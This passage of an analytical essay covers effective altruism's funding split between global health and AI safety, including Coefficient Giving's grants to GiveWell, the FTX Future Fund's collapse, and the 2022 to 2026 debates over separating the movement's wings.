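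The same conversion explains why money went to GiveWell in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's threshold of 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's threshold was 6x, or about 1,330x in Coefficient Giving's units, so GiveWell's weakest grants did about a third more good per dollar than the weakest grants Coefficient Giving would now make itself. Moving money to GiveWell until the two thresholds were equal would do more good without spending more.

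### The sums side by side

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. In December 2025 it added $175 million for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised that year's figure to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the corresponding sums for the longtermist wing.

| Year | GiveWell's recommendations | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
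|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $100 million planned | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | About $100 million planned | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion committed | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September |

The two billion-dollar figures measure different things. The money for GiveWell's recommendations is a budget, much of it for grants that GiveWell had yet to find. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that by 30 November Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373.4 million. The AI team had committed almost as much, $352 million, in August alone. Its commitments include large grants to named organisations, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Some of that money will be paid over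 several years, including $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI.

GiveWell's accounts show a similar delay. It raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year and directed $427 million (GiveWell, 2026). A large donation in one year may therefore pay for bed nets in the next.

Totals for 2025 are harder to compare. The magazine Jacobin counted about $490 million for long-term causes and $150 million for global health and development, a ratio of more than three to one. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports "over $400 million" in approved grants for people and farm animals. The $150 million and $400 million figures can both be right, because global health and development is only part of a portfolio that also funds animal welfare, scientific research, housing reform and campaigns on foreign aid. Comparing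 Jacobin's long-term figure with the whole portfolio gives a split closer to 55 to 45 in favour of long-term causes. Those two sums total about $890 million and probably miss some grants, since Berger reported that the organisation had directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

The 2025 split roughly matched the 2018 update's prediction for long-term work. GiveWell's share was also on course, because in December 2025 the staff expected its recommendations to receive a little over 10 percent of 2026 giving. After the July increase it no longer was, because Coefficient Giving would have to give away $10 billion in the year for a $1 billion commitment to be a tenth of the total.

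### People and animals in one total

The $400 million figure does not separate spending on humans from spending on animals, a long-standing complaint. Vasco, the commenter who objected under Open Philanthropy's 2024 EA Forum post, estimated that campaigns for chickens were 680 times as cost-effective as the funder's bar. If the organisation disagreed, Vasco wrote, it should "at least be transparent" about its views. A member of the communications team replied that an earlier forum comment by Oehlsen was still the best summary of the organisation's thinking.

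The figure of 680 depends on contested estimates of how much chickens suffer, but the complaint is fair even without it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy treated how much weight to give animals as one of its most important choices, and readers can't tell from the 2025 total how it has been making that choice.

### Why spend so much in 2026?

Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending earlier was that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. Charities fund their best opportunities first, so if a lean year is followed by a rich one, good projects go unfunded in the first year and donors fund weaker ones in the second. Spending earlier evens out the funding and gives charities time to hire and to expand into new regions before the larger sums arrive. GiveWell has already grown from 38 researchers to 79 in about two years.

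AI was a secondary reason. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, it could make the world vastly richer, and poor countries would then need less health aid. A fixed amount of health money would therefore do more good if donors spent it before that happens. The organisation and Good Ventures generally accept this argument, though Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the GHW work, disagree about when such AI will come. The staff also see AI safety as urgent because they think the time for useful work may be short. As late as March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

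GiveWell was a convenient place to send the health money because it could absorb a large sum without Coefficient Giving having to hire many more people. Berger also valued GiveWell's safer grants as a modest form of worldview diversification alongside his organisation's riskier bets on policy and research. Worldview diversification had once determined how the whole budget was divided, but it was now a secondary argument for one part of it. Reid, who shared responsibility for that part with Berger, thought the comparison of bars already captured the benefit of diversifying.

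In July Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a "one-off surge", and in September its *Request for Proposals* (2026) for new grantmaking funds still called the GHW increase temporary. On 30 November Reid announced another $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for its expanded malaria work across 2027 and 2028. With the earlier $1 billion, this makes $4.5 billion over three years. Reid attributed the increase mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give faster.

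### Waiting for the AI fortunes

Much of the expected money depends on the share prices of AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. In a widely shared estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, about 37 times what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

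Little of this money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much they will give to causes that either wing of EA favours. OpenAI has not gone public. In August its finance chief told staff it would do so in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, and weak investor interest had led the company to lower its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

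Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Some AI money may go directly to bed nets. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation announced that it will receive part of what those investments produce.

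The present-day wing is therefore exposed to a downturn in the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft thought the chance was "not that low". Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the assets behind its forecast are extremely volatile and that the money may never come. Its two arguments for spending health money early could also both fail if AI stalls, because the new donors would have less to give and the poverty that AI was expected to relieve would remain.

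## What was the quarrel of 2022 to 2024 about, and what did the collapse of FTX change?

By 2022 people on the EA Forum often complained that EA had become "just longtermism". Open Philanthropy's grants didn't support this complaint. Since 2012 it had given more to global health and development than to any other cause. This was also true of its grants from January 2021 onwards, though AI risk was a closer second in that period.

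The complaint was more accurate about what newcomers read. One commenter counted the pages of the EA Handbook, a standard introduction to the movement, and found that AI filled 45.7 percent of the sections on causes. *Proposal*, a Forum post from early 2023 that called for longtermism to have its own organisation, repeated the figure and added that the Handbook's articles on poverty and animals spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose those causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, replied that the Handbook had since changed, but *Proposal* called the changes minor. The Forum's sidebar recommended a series on motivation, the Handbook, and Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century. A commenter counted these as one and a half longtermist texts and less than half a text for everything else.

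One complaint, a widely shared tweet from April 2022, understated how many talks on global health there had been at an EA conference in Boston. In a comment on *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence* (2022), someone who had checked the programme reported five talks on global health, six on animal welfare, and four talks and a panel on AI. But another commenter described a real change. This person had come to EA through evidence-based giving, drifted away, and returned for an online conference in 2020. There, people whose profiles mentioned global health said they were switching to AI, and the popular arguments rested on thought experiments instead of trials.

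Others worried about who could still take part. *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0* (2022) used a table to show how a frugal movement built around bed nets and strong evidence had become a rich one built around AI and speculative argument. A commenter who built AI models for a living replied that even they couldn't tell which AI safety charities were effective, whereas anyone could understand how to save a life with a bed net. The commenter suggested making longtermism a separate brand, perhaps "22nd Century Philanthropy". *Proposal* later added that poverty charities could attract many ordinary donors with "a small nudge", but EA organisations had neglected this outreach because it didn't work for longtermism.

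In reply, one long-time member argued that nearly every global health organisation popular in EA's early days still existed, and that almost all probably had more money than in 2013. Another answered that the totals were misleading, because global health's share of EA funding had fallen from nearly all in 2012 to 54 percent in 2022. On the same figures, animal welfare's share had peaked at 16 percent in 2019 and might be down to 5 percent. Both were right, because total EA funding had grown so much that global health could receive more money even as its share fell.

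A different defence was that EA exists to follow arguments about how to do the most good. A commenter on *EA and Global Poverty* agreed that longtermism had gained ground and thought it should have, saying EA "would have lost its soul" if it had kept its old views to spare its members' feelings. This is a good defence of the people who changed their minds, but a weaker one of the introductory course for students, which devoted three of its five sections on causes to longtermism and, according to one critic, included no criticism of it.

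### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly one of the movement's two main hopes for funding, alongside Moskovitz and Tuna. In May 2022 MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, planned to give at least $100 million to longtermist projects in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. The wider FTX Foundation had earmarked about $20 million for other charity.

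In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Epistemic institutions, such as forecasting | 21 | $8 million |
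| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Everything else | 47 | About $23 million |

Nearly two thirds of the money went to the first three areas. Global health was not on the list at all.

The fund was also an experiment in giving money away quickly. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and its staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The largest grants included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, but 119 of the 262 grants were for less than $50,000, many of them to students or people changing careers.

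FTX failed in November 2022, when its customers tried to withdraw deposits that it couldn't repay. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced their departure within days of the crisis in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, and MacAskill, who had advised the fund, signed with them. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

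*Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by September. Shortly before the crash, the FTX Foundation said $90 million had gone through the fund. If all of that had reached recipients, about $70 million was still unpaid. The bigger loss was the fortune itself, which would have paid for grants on that scale for more than a century.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but many of the fund's grantees asked it for help. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments for about a month and set a higher bar afterwards. It expected no immediate change to its global health work. Forum users disagreed about how much it should help. One wanted it to spend more on longtermist projects for a year or so. Another argued that FTX's support didn't prove a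 project was good, and proposed three months of funding to help the weaker ones close. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. Almost all the immediate financial damage was therefore on the longtermist side, while the damage to EA's reputation affected everyone who used the name.

### Did longtermism share the blame?

*Proposal* held that EA's crisis had come "entirely from the longtermists". It argued that longtermists had courted very rich donors because their cause was too strange for most people, and that this was why MacAskill had been so close to Bankman-Fried. Some critics quoted longtermist philosophy, which they thought could excuse bad behaviour for the sake of a good enough future. Moskovitz instead blamed EA as a whole, writing that it had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient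 way to rationalise it.

MacAskill replied that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and quoted warnings that he and Ord had published before FTX collapsed. Kahn noticed that these warnings were partly about consequences, because they said the scandal from doing harm would hurt the cause more than the harm could help it. That argument would do little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught.

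Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the EA advice to take a highly paid job and donate much of the income. This account doesn't point to longtermism in particular, since the idea was familiar in EA well before the longtermist turn. A commenter under *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0* recalled that common criticisms of early EA were really criticisms of earning to give. A longtermist wrote under *Proposal* that if they stopped believing in their cause and in animal welfare, they might well be living frugally and earning to give for poverty charities.

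The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted MacAskill's tweet that earning to give "in no way justifies fraud". Very few people who followed the advice to earn to give committed fraud, but the advice can tempt a reckless person whichever cause they favour. Someone who thinks about trillions of future lives may accept almost any gamble, and someone who thinks about bed nets can tell themselves that a dishonest fortune would save many children's lives. Longtermism is therefore a much better explanation of where the FTX money went than of how Bankman-Fried got it.

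### Should the wings separate?

*Proposal* argued for separation partly because of the scandal, but also because the two wings needed different kinds of people. In its view, AI safety was looking for a few exceptional researchers, and a slightly weaker one might accidentally speed up dangerous AI. Poverty and animal charities could use far more people, and an average recruit would do no such harm. By telling everyone it needed rare talent, the movement was turning away people the present-day wing wanted.

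One longtermist replied that the present-day wing would be worse off alone. Most of the people who ran EA's shared projects were longtermists, and if they left, there might be nobody to maintain the Forum, the conferences and the pooled donation funds. Others thought this was exaggerated. By one estimate, the Forum needed only one or two full-time staff, and so did the funds. The longtermist answered that energetic people with good judgement were scarce. A defender of the present-day wing then pointed to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, as evidence that the wing already had such people.

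The best argument for a split came from a commenter who wanted neartermists to build their own new organisations over several years. The commenter wrote that someone who thinks AI risk is far more important can't honestly promote malaria nets as equally good, and shouldn't have to, but that recruits to global health won't stay in a movement that treats their work as second-class. Separate organisations would let each side make its case honestly. The commenter agreed that a split would be sad, but on this view it would also show respect.

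Several people objected that *Proposal* treated longtermists as invaders, when many had started out focused on global poverty and changed their minds. One asked whether the idea was to force Karnofsky back to GiveWell. Open Philanthropy already budgeted for the two sides separately. The wings still shared the brand, the conferences and the introductory materials, but little else.

Another commenter doubted that dividing causes into present-day and long-term was right, and sorted them by how respectable they seemed to outsiders. Trial-tested health programmes and work on nuclear risk looked respectable, while helping wild animals and aligning superintelligent AI looked speculative. A split made to repair EA's reputation might therefore separate respectable causes from speculative ones, with longtermists and neartermists on both sides.

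### Scott Alexander's defence

Alexander defended the whole movement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, both before and after the crash. In *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* (2022), he compared EA to a building. The foundation is the duty to help others systematically, traditionally by giving 10 percent of one's income, and to make that help go as far as possible. The particular causes are higher up, with AI risk near the top. He argued that someone who rejects AI risk should move down a level, to farm animals or to poor people abroad, and keep giving. The reasoning in "I think AI risk is stupid, so I'm against effective altruism" is therefore mistaken.

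This is right about a person's duty to give, but it doesn't settle whether they should support the movement. A reader could accept the lower floors, donate to bed nets for life, and still think that EA's conferences and career advice do harm by sending people to the top floors. Alexander anticipated that reply and said he found the question of personal duty more interesting.

He returned to the subject in November 2023 with *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, after a year of criticism over FTX and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive. He credited EA with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, moving 400 million chickens out of cages, and founding the field of AI safety. By his estimate, EA charities were then saving around 50,000 lives a year, slightly more than the United States would save by ending gun violence, AIDS and melanoma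 and preventing a 9/11-scale attack. He called the two wings natural allies because the few people who care about neglected tropical diseases tend to care also about the next pandemic or human extinction.

On the EA Forum, Lifland criticised Alexander's essay. He pointed out that a tiny cut in extinction risk would do as much good as saving 200,000 lives, even if future people count for nothing. Most of the movement's leaders put such risks first, so by their own standards the AI achievements listed in the essay mattered much more than the malaria nets. But several of those AI achievements might have done harm, including a training method that helped make ChatGPT possible and the founding of Anthropic, a competitor in the race to build AI. A defender answered that Alexander was writing for people who cared about lives saved today and was entitled to argue from their premises. Alexander later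 admitted a mistake, and Lifland accepted that this answered some of his criticism.

A second critic wrote that without EA, a movement devoted only to evidence-based global health might have formed and might have saved even more lives. The writer Freddie deBoer made a similar argument to the general public in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. He argued that any sincere giver would support the good parts of EA, and that its distinctive parts, including longtermism, are bad. In his view, people should keep supporting malaria prevention but abandon the movement.

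Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that nearly everyone approves of effective giving but few people do it. He compared EA to Alcoholics Anonymous, which exists because wanting to stop drinking is different from stopping, and doubted that he would have given much without his own pledge. He was "less impressed" than others by the division between poverty and existential risk. He thought anyone who seriously tries to work out where a donation does most good will feel the pull of existential risk, even if they resist it. He knew believers in AI risk who had spent ten hours on a spreadsheet comparing it with malaria, given up, and donated to both.

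In his proposal, DeBoer underestimates how much the movement did to provide the bed nets, since people had to build GiveWell and persuade donors to use it. But Alexander's answer supports comparing causes more than it supports having one organisation for all of them.

### Two camps, or a spectrum?

Surveys suggest that support for longtermism varied by degree across the movement rather than dividing it cleanly. In the 2020 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities ran, global poverty had the highest average rating of any cause, according to *EA and Global Poverty*. But respondents who were more involved in EA were more likely to support longtermist causes, as a commenter under *Proposal* pointed out. Both results predate the Future Fund and *What We Owe the Future*, so neither Bankman-Fried's money nor the publicity for MacAskill's book can explain them.

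This pattern explains much of the quarrel. The people who wrote handbooks and organised conferences were among the most involved, and they presented the movement as it looked to them, which was not how many ordinary members saw it. The pattern can also arise without anybody changing their mind, if people who prefer global health get less out of EA events and stop coming. One commenter noted that a conference is more useful to someone choosing an AI research agenda than to someone who simply gives a tenth of their income to GiveWell's top charity.

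Even the most committed effective altruists did not all agree on priorities. In a 2023 survey of 30 CEA staff, 23 thought existential risk from AI should be a top priority, but only 13 called it the biggest problem facing humanity. Another 7 chose global health and 6 chose animal welfare.

### AI safety moves out

80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025. Its list of the world's most pressing problems was already mostly longtermist, and *Proposal* had complained that ordinary visitors would read the list as EA's general advice. The new focus made the organisation's priorities clearer, but gave people interested in poverty or animals less reason to use one of the movement's best-known services.

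In June 2026 a Forum user revived the terms "EA 1.0" and "EA 2.0" to describe how critics and defenders of the two wings talk past each other. A critic says forecasts of superintelligent AI lack good evidence, and a defender answers by praising GiveWell's use of randomised trials. Readers voted the post down, partly over other accusations it made, but this observation fits some of the arguments about Alexander's 200,000 lives. One reader preferred the terms "global health" and "longtermism". The author replied that those names would leave out the many people in AI safety who are not longtermists.

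The Trump administration also attacked EA in 2026, and that October the writer Abi Olvera replied that AI safety was becoming a separate movement. *Proposal* had called for longtermists to leave so that the present-day wing could recover its reputation. By 2026, people in AI safety had their own reasons to distance themselves somewhat from EA.
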